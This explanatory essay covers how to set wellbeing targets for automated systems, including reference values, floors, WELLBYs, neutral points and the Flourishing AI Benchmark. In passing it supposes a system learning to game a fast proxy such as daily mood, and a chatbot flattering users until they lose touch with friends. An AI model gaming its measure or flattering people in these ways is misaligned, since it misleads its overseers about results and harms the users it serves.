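# How to set wellbeing targets for automated systems

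## What a reference value does in a wellbeing objective

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Psychologists and governments have long measured it, mostly with surveys, and some designers now want to build such measures into automated systems such as sleep apps, video recommendations, chatbots and a university's support services. To set a target for such a system, someone has to specify which aspects of life it tracks, what level of each counts as good enough or ideal, and who decides.

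*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues that flourishing, a broad notion of wellbeing that includes health, meaning, agency and social trust, should become a governing objective for AI systems. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also want AI to actively support flourishing, not just avoid harm, but they warn against treating wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise. "Optimise wellbeing" could describe either proposal, so it helps to first explain how a system uses a target.

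### The feedback loop

The standard example is a home thermostat, which *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* (2023), by design researchers at Delft University of Technology, applies to wellbeing. A sensor reads the room temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the temperature the user has chosen. The controller turns the heater on if the reading is too low and off if it is too high. The room warms or cools, and the cycle repeats with a new reading.

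In *Principles of Feedback Control*, the psychologists Carver and Scheier (1998) give the parts more general names: an input function (the sensor), a comparator, an output function and a reference value. In a wellbeing system, the reference value is the level of some aspect of life that the system compares with the measured level to decide what to do. Suppose a sleep app has a reference value of 75 out of 100 and reads a score of 60 from a wristband. Because the score is below 75, the app dims the phone at ten o'clock. Without the reference value, it would have no reason to respond to the score.

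The analogy fails in one important way because a person, unlike a room, has their own standard. *Perceptual control theory*, which *To Mix or Not To Mix?* credits to Powers, holds that all living things run on such feedback loops but set the standard themselves, whereas a machine gets its standard from a human operator. Yu (2026), in *A Cybernetic Perspective on Psychological Wellness*, similarly treats wellness as a set of goal states that people actively regulate. A wellbeing system therefore acts on someone who is already regulating their own state. If the app targets eight hours of sleep and its user, a musician on tour, has settled for six, the two feedback loops work against each other.

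A detailed account of AI for wellbeing along these lines comes from van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*. They divide the work into four tasks:

- Modelling means deciding what wellbeing consists of in a given setting and which features of the system affect it. Physical health may matter most in a diet app and social connection on a social network, and designers have no agreed procedure for choosing. Causes are also hard to separate. A teenager's eating habits may change because of an Instagram feed, or because of a break-up.
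- Assessing means turning experience into numbers. People's own reports seem to be the best guide, but nobody wants a questionnaire every time they open an app. Platforms fall back on behaviour, such as hours of use, although research on how behaviour relates to reported wellbeing is "limited and inconclusive".
- Designing means choosing what the system can do. The options go well beyond the algorithm: a video service could change its autoplay setting, or the figures its board looks at.
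- Optimising means working out whether the system is getting closer to its goal, and whether the goal is still the right one. This is awkward when wellbeing changes slowly and software adjusts itself quickly.

Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that the last task has no optimal solution. Features that bring people together can limit their freedom to spend time as they like, and what suits one person may not suit the family. They recommend small steps and "satisficing" (settling for good enough), and advise against reducing wellbeing to one metric.

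The Delft framework uses a textbook definition of an intelligent agent as one that picks the actions it expects will maximise a performance measure, and illustrates it with a thermostat. A thermostat set to 20 degrees stops heating when the room reaches that temperature, so it fits the definition only if the performance measure is closeness to the chosen temperature. A great deal therefore depends on how the designer writes that measure.

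### An early standard

The IEEE 7010 standard, an early attempt to bring wellbeing measures into system design, left the reference value largely open. IEEE (2020), a professional association of engineers, published it in May of that year and still lists it as active. It is a "recommended practice", which is weaker than a mandatory standard. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who sat on the working group, describe a cycle of five activities in *IEEE 7010*. An organisation consults its users and other people whom the product might affect. It picks indicators from twelve domains, including health, work, culture, environment and satisfaction with life. It collects data before and after people use the product, analyses the data to improve the product, and then repeats the cycle.

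This cycle compares people's wellbeing with a baseline, which is either how the same people were doing earlier or how similar people are doing. The baseline is a limited kind of reference value, because it can show that users sleep better than they did in March but not whether they sleep well enough. Schiff and colleagues had no cases of real use to report at the time and worked with hypothetical ones.

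Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, extended the method with another invented example, an AI assistant that suggests games and reading for parents and children. The assistant could help disadvantaged families a good deal, but it could also reduce the time parents spend with their children. Havrda and Rakova therefore want the people affected to keep revising the list of impacts. They add that metrics are prone to gaming and should be only one tool among several.

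### The choices inside "optimise wellbeing"

A designer who goes further and sets a target has to fill in something like this:

total penalty = Σᵢ Σₖ aᵢ · bₖ · L(yᵢₖ, rᵢₖ)

Here *i* indexes people and *k* indexes aspects of life, such as sleep or friendship. The measured level is *y* and the reference value is *r*. The function *L* turns the gap between them into a penalty, and *a* and *b* are the weights on people and aspects. The system looks for actions that make the total small.

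Each symbol stands for a decision. The range of *k* determines which aspects of wellbeing count, and anything left out has no weight. The values of *r* determine what level is good enough or ideal, and whether that level is the same for everyone or specific to each person. *L* determines how to treat deviations, including whether too much is as bad as too little. The weights determine how much sleep is worth how much friendship, and whether one person's gain can offset another's loss. The formula doesn't show who makes these decisions, so it could be identical in two systems even if a company chose the numbers in one and the users chose them in the other.

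### Three shapes of objective

The shape of *L* is easiest to see with one person and one score, as in the sleep app, where the score *y* runs from 0 to 100 and *r* = 75. The app could maximise *y*, penalise its squared distance from *r*, or penalise only its shortfall below *r*.

| Sleep score y | Maximise y (higher is better) | Penalise (y − r)² (lower is better) | Penalise max(0, r − y) (lower is better) |
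|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 225 | 15 |
| 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 225 | 0 |

Under maximisation, a higher score is always better, so the reference value has no effect on what the app does. Subtracting 75 from every score doesn't change how the app ranks actions. At 90 it will still try to reach 95, and if the objective includes only sleep, it will sacrifice all of the user's evenings with friends to get there.

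The squared penalty makes *r* a setpoint, so overshooting it counts as a miss. At a score of 90, the app would try to make this person sleep worse. That is absurd for a quality score but less so for hours in bed, since someone might reasonably consider both five and eleven hours a problem. The penalty also grows quickly with distance from *r*, so going from 60 to 61 removes 29 units of penalty, while going from 74 to 75 removes one.

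With the shortfall penalty, *r* becomes a floor. Each point below 75 adds one unit of penalty and points above 75 earn nothing, so an app can stop intervening once its user reaches 75.

The shape of the penalty also affects fairness. If an app can raise either a user at 30 or a user at 65 by ten points, maximisation gives it no reason to prefer one over the other. The plain shortfall penalty doesn't either, since both options reduce the total shortfall by ten. The squared penalty falls by 800 if the app helps the first user and by only 100 if it helps the second. A designer who wants a floor that puts the worst-off first can therefore square the shortfall, and the objective will still ignore differences above *r*.

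Floors have two further limits. If the floor is so high that nobody reaches it, such as 100 on this scale, reducing shortfalls is the same as maximising. And if the app adds up shortfalls across aspects of life, it would still accept a new 14-point shortfall in friendship to remove a 15-point shortfall in sleep. To prevent that, a designer needs a non-compensatory rule, under which gains on one aspect cannot make up for a serious loss on another. A weighted sum can't express such a rule in general, whatever the shape of *L*.

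Designers can also combine maximising with thresholds. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method for steering a language model's answers without retraining it. SITAlign optimises one main objective and requires the other criteria only to reach acceptable thresholds. Those thresholds concern the quality of a model's answers, not anyone's life, but the same structure could also work for a wellbeing objective.

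### Who can be wrong about a person's good

The list of aspects and the level of *r* must come from outside this arithmetic, and they depend partly on what wellbeing is. Philosophers have three main theories of wellbeing. Hedonism holds that it is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Desire theories hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theories hold that several things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and happiness, make a life better for the person living it, whether or not that person wants them.

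The theories differ over who can be mistaken about a person's wellbeing. On a hedonist view, people know best how they feel now, but they may forecast their future feelings badly, and a system with enough data might forecast them better. On this view, people can also be wrong to care about anything besides experience. Robert Nozick tested this idea in 1974 by imagining a machine that gives people any experience they like while their bodies float in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, and a hedonist has to reply that they are turning down a better life, perhaps out of attachment to the one they know.

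Desire theories give the person much more authority. People can still get the facts wrong, including whether they have what they want. A parent who wrongly believes that their child has died wants the child to be alive, and that desire is satisfied. But if someone's deepest wish is to count blades of grass, a committed desire theorist has no grounds for calling that wish mistaken. The weak point of these theories is that wants change. Derek Parfit imagined a person with a guaranteed supply of an addictive drug, who would have strong desires and satisfy them every day. That life scores highly on a simple count of satisfied desires, and a system that can shape what its users want could earn a high score in the same way.

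On an objective list theory, people can be wrong about which ends are good for them. A hermit who denies that friends would do him any good may be mistaken. The theory therefore allows paternalism, which is overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good, but doesn't require it, since autonomy can be on the list. Critics object that a miserable life is hard to call good for the person living it, even if it has everything else on the list. Some philosophers respond by counting an item only when the person appreciates it.

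Suppose a man sleeps five hours a night and tells the app he likes it that way. A hedonist would want to know how he feels during the day. A desire theorist would ask what he wants, possibly after explaining the effects of short sleep. A list theorist might count the damage to his health as a loss of wellbeing, whatever he answered.

### Why harm may be easier to agree on

The theories differ much less about bad lives than about ideal ones. Constant pain feels bad, almost everyone in constant pain wants it to stop, and health belongs on any plausible list of goods. A designer can act on this agreement without first deciding which theory is right. For better lives, the theories diverge: more pleasure is the improvement under one and more achievement under another, while people's desires vary widely.

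Karl Popper made a political argument of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he favoured small reforms against concrete problems such as poverty and unemployment over grand plans for "a higher kind of happiness", and held that "human misery is the most urgent problem of a rational public policy". He preferred small reforms partly because people can learn from their errors, whereas the results of a sweeping reform are too tangled to trace back to a cause. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that avoiding harm is easier, more measurable and justifiable whatever values are at stake.

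This argument supports the choice of aspects more than the choice of level, because people who agree that exhaustion is bad may still disagree about whether the floor should be 60 or 70. Laukkonen and colleagues also object that a system which only avoids harm has nothing to aim at among the many behaviours that are merely "not-unsafe". They want individuals and communities to choose those aims, and they distinguish guidance that a person has authorised from goals that someone else has defined on the person's behalf.

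### Five positions on the target

Five positions answer these questions differently:

- Set minimum levels against serious harm, treat them as floors, and leave what lies above them to the people concerned.
- Raise life satisfaction, which is people's own rating of their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10, and count every extra point as a gain.
- Let each person set the target, including how much happiness, health or company is enough.
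- Let a culture or community set the target for its members, according to its own idea of a good life.
- Protect people's ability to pursue their own goals, without fixing in advance what those goals should be or how satisfied people should end up.

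## Setting minimum levels against serious harm

Suppose an automated system ranks applications to a university's hardship fund. One student needs money for food. Another eats badly by choice to save for a telescope, and wants the telescope more than the first student wants food. If the system ranks requests by how much each student wants them met, it will put the telescope first. Most people would pay for the food instead, and the case for minimum levels begins by explaining why.

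### Strength of desire and strength of claim

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, used a starker example. A man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. He evidently wants the monument more than the food, but Scanlon argued that it doesn't follow that his claim on others for help with the monument is as strong as a claim for help in getting enough to eat.

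Scanlon was looking for the standard that people use, or ought to use, when they compare what different people gain and lose. Nearly every moral theory needs one. Scanlon notes that measuring how equal people's shares are, or defending a system of rights, requires such comparisons. A subjective standard relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and any other standard is objective. Subjective standards rank the urgency of people's claims in ways that clash badly with most people's intuitions, and in practice people seem to use objective ones.

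So designers shouldn't weight different aspects of life directly by how badly users want things. Doing so would also reward exaggeration, because a student could move up the queue by reporting a stronger desire.

The argument concerns only what other people owe the man. He may still be right that the monument would make his life better than good meals would. The argument also leaves open whether he may waive the minimum level and take help with the monument instead.

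Scanlon also admitted that the reasons for using an objective standard seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". The natural reason to call food more urgent than a monument is that hunger is a more serious loss. But if hunger is more serious only because other people have a stronger duty to relieve it, the argument is circular. Anyone defending minimum levels therefore needs to explain what makes a harm serious without assuming that duty.

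### Needs as conditions for acting at all

Len Doyal and Ian Gough offered such an account in their 1991 book *A Theory of Human Need*, and Gough later summarised and defended it in *Lists and thresholds*. On their account, a person suffers serious harm when something leaves them fundamentally unable to pursue their own idea of a good life. Whatever their goals, they can no longer take a proper part in the life around them. Anxiety and unhappiness don't count as serious harm in themselves.

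Doyal and Gough then ask what anyone in any culture needs in order to act. They identify two basic needs, physical health (including survival) and autonomy. At its most basic, autonomy means being able to form aims, choose how to pursue them and learn from the results. It depends on a person's mental capacities, their understanding of their own culture and some real opportunities to take part in it.

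This partly resolves the circularity. The monument builder needs a working body and mind to build the monument, so he has a reason to care about health that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of duty. But that reason may not justify a decent diet, because he could need rather less food than that to keep lifting stones.

Every society expects things of its members, such as obeying the law and raising their children. It makes no sense to expect this of people who lack the means to do it, so a society that imposes duties owes its members whatever they need to carry them out. In a large society most members are strangers to one another, and Doyal and Gough conclude that only the state can guarantee help on that scale. The argument is weaker for people who can't carry out duties at all, such as someone with advanced dementia, although hardly anyone would want to leave them below a minimum level.

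Health and autonomy are too abstract to measure with a sensor or a survey, so Doyal and Gough add eleven "intermediate needs". Roughly speaking, six serve physical health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe work, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and childbearing, and health care. The other five serve autonomy: a secure childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security and education. An item qualifies only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. Sexual relationships are excluded because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. The list can be revised as evidence about particular harms improves, and Doyal and Gough want the people affected to revise it alongside experts.

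Many different goods can meet the same need. People can get adequate nutrition from rice or from bread, so a floor should apply to nutrition rather than to particular foods. Doyal and Gough also hold that one domain of need can't be traded against another, so better housing doesn't make up for contaminated water. A weighted sum can't in general express this non-compensatory rule.

Critics have objected to the list on several grounds. Soper (1993), in *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of the book, pointed out that more abstract claims about universal needs are less controversial but also less useful for deciding what to provide. Gough reports Des Gasper's objection that a theory built on avoiding harm went too far in demanding the best achievable health and the freedom to criticise one's own culture. Gasper also thought that the theory left out too much of life, including sex and religion.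 He advised keeping a narrow list for agreeing on minimum requirements and a separate, broader one for the good life. Gough accepted much of the criticism, which is mostly helpful for setting minimum levels because that requires only the narrow list.

### Putting suffering first

Karl Popper argued for a similar priority on different grounds. The page *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* reproduces the central passages of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where he denies that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. He argues that suffering calls directly for help, while nothing comparable obliges anyone to increase the happiness of "a man who is doing well anyway". Earlier utilitarians such as Henry Sidgwick had held that, complications aside, removing some amount of suffering was as valuable as adding the same amount of happiness.

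Popper called the asymmetry "not one for rational argument", but he did give a political argument for it. Rulers who aim at the greatest happiness can use that aim to excuse a benevolent dictatorship, because they can always claim that more interference would make people happier. He wanted public policy to fight avoidable misery and to leave the increase of happiness mainly to private initiative. The same reasoning applies to an app, which has limited occasions to intervene if its only job is to keep people out of misery.

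The best-known objection to minimising suffering is that it seems to imply we should painlessly kill everyone, although some philosophers dispute this. Software can have the same problem if its objective adds up shortfalls across people and drops people from the total when they die, because each death of someone below the minimum then improves the score. The designer has to count death as the largest possible shortfall, which fits Doyal and Gough's view that survival is a basic need.

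Popper's approach and Doyal and Gough's would also set different minimum levels. Popper's is concerned with suffering, so it would cover a man in deep grief, who may be suffering terribly even though his health and his ability to run his life are intact. It would not cover a cheerful ten-year-old who has never been to school. Doyal and Gough's approach would, because her autonomy is at risk. A designer who considers both cases serious needs minimum levels on both kinds of measure.

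### How a floor enters an objective

The simplest method is the shortfall penalty, which the system weighs against everything else in its objective. A stricter method is to make the floor a constraint:

maximise G, subject to yᵢₖ ≥ rₖ for every person *i* and every protected aspect *k*

Here *G* measures whatever else the system is meant to achieve, such as convenience or output. The system first discards every action that would leave someone below a floor, however high its *G*, then chooses the remaining action with the highest *G*.

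But some people are usually below a floor already. If a user has a chronic illness and nothing the system can do would raise their health score to the floor, every action breaks the constraint, so none is permissible. Designers can fix this by having the system first make shortfalls as small as it can, then use *G* only to choose between actions that do equally well on shortfalls. Philosophers call this strict priority, or lexical priority, after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties.

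A designer can also leave the objective alone and put the floor in the rules for approving the system. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen took this route in *Optimising for Flourishing*, which they published in August 2026. Their proposed reward for an AI system is:

R = αΠ + βF

Π is what automated systems usually maximise, such as profit, engagement or output. *F* is flourishing, a weighted sum of six dimensions of wellbeing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. The weights α and β set how much Π and *F* count.

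Nothing in this reward works as a floor. Suppose the six dimensions have equal weights, and a system raises five of them by 6 points each while relational wellbeing drops by 24. *F* still goes up by one point. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen recognise this danger, and they say that an organisation should ordinarily approve or expand a system only if it meets five conditions:

1. The system produces a net gain in flourishing for the resources it uses, compared with what would have happened without it.
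2. No important dimension of flourishing falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time horizons and assumptions about what caused the change.
5. The system does at least as well as feasible alternative designs.

The second condition is the minimum level. The third covers large drops that end above that level. For example, a group could fall from 90 to 65 on some dimension and still be above a minimum of 60.

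Ruan, Teubner and Bremen illustrate the five conditions with an invented company that introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success, but it would not automatically pass the five conditions. The company would have to redesign the system, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers a say in the new workflow, and then measure again.

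Ruan, Teubner and Bremen describe their equations as representations of an idea. They have not estimated the equations from data, calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and they say that the framework isn't ready to serve as an AI system's reward function.

The floor is part of the approval rule, so it doesn't affect what the system optimises between reviews, and trials wouldn't fix this. A system that learns from αΠ + βF will still reduce relational wellbeing whenever doing so raises the other terms by more, and the organisation won't find out until the next measurement. Read literally, the second condition also requires everyone to end up above the threshold. If the threshold is 50 and loneliness already puts a group at 30, a system that lifts them to 45 would fail. The condition works better as a ban on pushing people below the threshold, or further below it.

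### A softer version: the geometric mean

Designers who want to discourage very low scores without setting a minimum level can replace the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which is found by multiplying *n* scores together and taking the *n*th root. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of about 63, but their geometric mean is the cube root of 81,000, or about 43.

The low score has more influence because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Raising the 10 to 11 adds about 1.4 points to the result, while raising one of the 90s to 91 adds less than 0.2. If any score is zero, the result is zero.

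*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how well language models' answers support human flourishing. The benchmark has 1,229 questions across seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of the questions have a correct answer. The rest ask for advice, and other language models, instructed to act as experts in each dimension, grade the replies. A dimension's score is the geometric mean of three scores: one for correct answers, one for advice on that dimension, and one for how well advice on other subjects handles it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

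The table compares the two kinds of average. The two model rows use scores from the benchmark, and the others are made up.

| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 10 | 63 | 43 |
| GPT-4o mini on character: 6, 85, 82 | 58 | 34 |
| o3 on all seven dimensions: 87, 79, 43, 88, 68, 66, 83 | 73 | 72 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100, 100, 13 | 71 | 51 |

The method works as intended for GPT-4o mini, which gave good advice but answered only 6 per cent of the factual character questions correctly. Its score drops from 58 to 34. The result for OpenAI's o3 is less encouraging. It had the highest overall score of the 28 models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, despite scoring only 43 on faith. When only one of the seven dimensions has a moderately low score, the geometric mean takes off less than two points.

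Under the geometric mean, strong performance in one area can mask weakness in another, although Hilliard and colleagues write that the method ensures it can't. In the last two rows of the table, someone who goes from 50 on everything to 100, 100 and 13 ends up with a slightly higher geometric mean, even though one part of their life has become much worse. The method makes low scores harder to offset but still allows it, so it isn't a non-compensatory rule.

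A score of zero can also have little effect on the result. An answer that promotes harmful behaviour scores zero, but so does a useless answer, and the benchmark takes an ordinary average over answers before it applies any geometric mean. If one answer in fifty is harmful and the others score 90, the score for that component falls only from 90 to about 88. A designer who wants to rule out certain answers altogether would need a separate rule.

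The choice of dimensions can matter more than the kind of average. Hilliard and colleagues added faith to six dimensions from earlier research on flourishing, partly because surveys found that people active in a church tend to do better. Without the faith dimension, o3's overall score would rise from 72 to about 78. The benchmark measures the quality of answers, so a model could score well without improving anybody's life.

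### Where to draw the line

Any exact floor looks arbitrary. If the floor for sleep quality is 60, a student at 59 gets help and one at 60 doesn't, although their scores probably differ by less than the wristband's measurement error. Hilliard and colleagues call their pass mark of 90 "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because 100 seemed unrealistic and 80 might make models look readier than they are.

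Doyal and Gough have the most principled reply. They assume that each extra amount of food, shelter or schooling does less for health and autonomy than the one before, until more of it does nothing. They set the floor at the smallest amount that produces the best achievable health and autonomy, which they call the "minopt" (short for *minimum optimorum*). If the benefits really do level off, the floor can be found from data rather than chosen.

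Setting a minimum at the point where further benefits run out is plausible for clean water. For income or friendship, benefits may taper off so gradually that any level across a wide range is defensible. The method also raises minimum levels, because benefits can run out far above the level at which serious harm begins.

It also needs a measure of the best achievable health and autonomy. In practice, Doyal and Gough used the best-performing country, which in the late 1980s was Sweden. They used Costa Rica as the standard for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones. Soper objected that the rest of the world couldn't copy Sweden's use of energy. Gough concedes that comparing countries with the best performer in their income group hardly provides the independent threshold the theory promised.

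A more modest reply is that a line's exact position can be arbitrary even if its general area is not. Nobody can prove that people should be able to vote at 18 rather than at 18 and a month, but 6 would clearly be wrong. The designer's job is then to make the exact position matter less, and squaring the shortfall does this. With a floor of 60, a student at 58 adds 4 to the penalty and a student at 30 adds 900. If the floor moves to 62, the figures become 16 and 1,024. In both cases, the student at 30 accounts for nearly all of the penalty.

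Designers can also rerun the analysis with several floors. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen's fourth condition already requires this for weights and measures, and could easily cover thresholds. If a system passes with a floor of 55 and fails at 60, the people who set the floor should know that the decision depends on it. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen want stakeholders to help set thresholds, so that the organisation deploying the system doesn't decide alone. This gives people below the floor someone to complain to, though it doesn't make the number correct.

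### When a small shortfall blocks a large gain

Strict priority is harder to defend. Suppose a university can afford only one of two programmes, and its floor for sleep quality is again 60. One programme would raise a single student from 59 to 60. The other would raise 9,999 students from 65 to 85. Under strict priority, the university must help the one student, even if the other programme would help a million.

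Severe needs raise the problem in another form, because some shortfalls remain however many resources go toward them. Gasper made this point about Doyal and Gough's demand for the best achievable health, at a time when medicine can keep elderly people alive at vast cost.

Giving shortfalls a heavy but finite weight would fix this problem, but it would still let small gains to many people outweigh serious harm to one. If each point of shortfall counts as much as 200 points of gain above the floor, the larger programme wins easily, with 199,980 points against 200. But the same weights would approve a third programme that gives 9,999 students one extra point each and lets one student fall from 60 to 15, because the gain counts as 9,999 and the loss as 9,000. Popper rejected this kind of exchange, in which one person is made miserable for the sake of small improvements in the lives of people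 who are already fine. A higher weight only raises the number of students needed to justify it.

No single weight avoids both results, but a designer can use different rules for small and large shortfalls. A university could set a level, such as 30, below which it never knowingly lets its system push anyone, whatever the gain to others. Between 30 and 60, it could give shortfalls a large but finite weight. Under these rules, the single student at 59 no longer blocks the large programme, and the system cannot choose the programme that drops someone to 15.

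The objection also applies at 30, where a fall from 30 to 29 would block any gain, but it is weaker there because anyone near that level is already in serious trouble. The rule also restricts only what the system does to people. A ban on pushing people below a severe level often requires no more than a redesign, whereas a duty to lift everyone above it before doing anything else could take the whole budget. Strict priority is defensible for the ban, but a heavy finite weight seems more reasonable for the duty to help.

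### Once everyone is above the floor

One objection is that a system that only avoids harm has nothing to aim at. This applies most clearly once everyone is above the minimum levels. Laukkonen and colleagues (May 2026) call the problem "floor without ceiling". A system can satisfy every rule against harm and still be mediocre, or do subtle, hard-to-measure damage over years of use. They compare the system with a doctor, whose job includes promoting health as well as preventing disease.

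They criticize safety training for AI models, which mostly teaches a model what to refuse. Wellbeing floors would catch some of the harms they worry about. A chatbot that flatters its users until they lose touch with their friends might never break a rule about dangerous content, but those users would eventually fall below a floor on close relationships.

Popper would answer that floors are meant to give no direction above them, because what people do there is their own business. That answer is more convincing for a government, which can often leave people alone, than for a video service, which has to put something at the top of the screen. Suppose a company uses the reward αΠ + βF but lets *F* count only shortfalls below the floors. While every available action keeps all users above the floors, *F* is the same whatever the system does, so only Π affects what it does next. If Π is engagement,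 the system will try to keep people watching as long as it can without pushing anyone below a floor. If the company wants to leave users free above the floors, it has to make a further design decision, such as letting them choose what the service ranks by.

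## Raising average life satisfaction

If designers want a system to keep improving people's lives once everyone is above the floors, they need to give it another goal. One well-developed proposal is to raise average life satisfaction. Surveys usually measure this by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). In the simplest version of the proposal, every extra point counts equally, whether it takes someone from 3 to 4 or from 8 to 9.

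### The case for a single score

The economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve make the argument in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, a chapter of their 2023 textbook. They build on Francis Hutcheson and Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the total happiness they produced. On this view, income, health and friendship matter because of what they do for people's experience of life, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally. When effects last for years, the quantity to maximise is:

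S = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ · Wᵢₜ

Here *W* is the wellbeing of person *i* in year *t*. The discount rate δ, officially 1.5 per cent a year in Britain, allows for uncertainty about the future.

One attraction of this target is that people judge their own lives. A musician who has given up sleep for her career can decide that the career matters more and report an 8 out of 10. The designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh sleep against friendship, because researchers can try to estimate how much each contributes to life satisfaction, though someone still has to decide that life satisfaction is the right thing to measure.

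A single score also makes different kinds of policy comparable. A university choosing between a loneliness programme and a careers service has no obvious way to compare friendships with jobs, but it can compare the two programmes if it can estimate how much each affects students' life satisfaction.

Layard and De Neve answer Popper's worry that the pursuit of happiness could excuse a benevolent dictatorship. They argue that freedom has a large effect on wellbeing, so a government that aims at wellbeing has a reason to offer opportunities that people can refuse. But this protection depends on the data, because the same aim would favour interference wherever it raised overall satisfaction.

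### The WELLBY and its price

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Raising ten people's satisfaction by half a point for two years produces ten WELLBYs.

The main official guide to using the WELLBY is *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, published for officials who compare ways of spending public money. The Treasury values one WELLBY at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices, whatever the person's income.

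The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one adapts a method by the economists Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel and starts from the government's value of £70,158 for a year in full health. People without health problems report a life satisfaction of about 8, and HM Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is as bad as death. A healthy year is therefore worth seven points, and £70,158 divided by seven is about £10,000. The higher estimate uses the relationship between income and life satisfaction, which implies that someone on average earnings would value a point at about £16,000.

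With a price per point, officials can compare very different problems on one scale. In HM Treasury's illustrative figures, going from moderate to mild loneliness adds about 0.7 points, worth £9,100 a year. Becoming unemployed takes away about 0.46 points, a loss of £5,980 a year on top of lost wages. HM Treasury is more confident about the unemployment figure because it's unclear how far loneliness causes low satisfaction.

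The OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* describes the method's wide use across government. One 2022 strategy document estimated that raising life satisfaction in the least satisfied quarter of places to the UK average would be worth £57 billion to £92 billion.

The government has not revised the value since 2021, although analysts adjust it for inflation and economic growth. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's general guide to appraisal, keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the supplementary guidance for the latest figure. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. She offered a meeting with a minister but announced no revision, according to *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

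Life satisfaction barely responds to small changes, which is a problem for app designers but mostly not for finance ministries. HM Treasury advises against using life satisfaction to value an extra trip to the cinema, and most of what an app does, such as dimming a phone at ten o'clock, is smaller than that. A designer would need a large, long trial to detect any effect, and will be tempted to use a faster proxy, such as daily mood, which a system may learn to game.

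### The neutral point

A system that maximises life satisfaction makes the same choices whatever reference value it uses, as long as its options affect only how well people live, not how long. To value an extra year of life, it needs a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A year at satisfaction *W* adds *W* − *N* WELLBYs, where *N* is the neutral point. A year at 7 therefore adds seven WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but two if it is 5.

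Suppose a health service can either give one patient ten more years at a life satisfaction of 7 or raise forty people's satisfaction by one point for a year. The second option produces 40 WELLBYs regardless of the neutral point. The first produces 70 if the neutral point is 0 and 20 if it is 5, so it is the better option only if the neutral point is below 3.

Dupret and Plant (2026) collected the survey evidence in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, a paper for the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing cost-effectively. The table gives the average answers, converted to a 0 to 10 scale where necessary.

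| What researchers asked about | Neutral point | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
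| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| The minimum acceptable for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

These figures average 2.82, or 2.58 if larger surveys count for more. With a neutral point of 2.82, the longer life in the health service example scores 41.8 WELLBYs and the alternative scores 40, a difference far too small to choose between them. Most of the samples are small, several of the surveys are unpublished, and some mixed different kinds of wellbeing in one scale.

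The wording of the question also matters a lot. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, people put "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" at 5.3 on average but were indifferent between being alive and dead at 1.3. These answers needn't conflict, because someone can be dissatisfied with their life and still very much want to go on living.

The right neutral point depends partly on what wellbeing is, so more surveys won't fully settle where it lies. Dupret and Plant suggest that a hedonist could put it at the middle of a happiness scale, where a person is neither happy nor unhappy. If wellbeing is a person's own judgement of their life, people may be entitled to set their own neutral points. Both ends of the plausible range have awkward results. If the neutral point is 5, extending the life of someone at 4 counts as a harm, while if it is 0, no life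 can be bad, even if it is spent in constant agony.

Layard and De Neve assume that a life satisfaction score of 0 is as bad as death, while HM Treasury's lower estimate uses a score of 1. This assumption also affects the monetary value of a WELLBY. If a score of 2 were as bad as death, a healthy year would be worth six points and the lower estimate would rise from £10,023 to £11,693. If the score were 5, the estimate would be £23,386.

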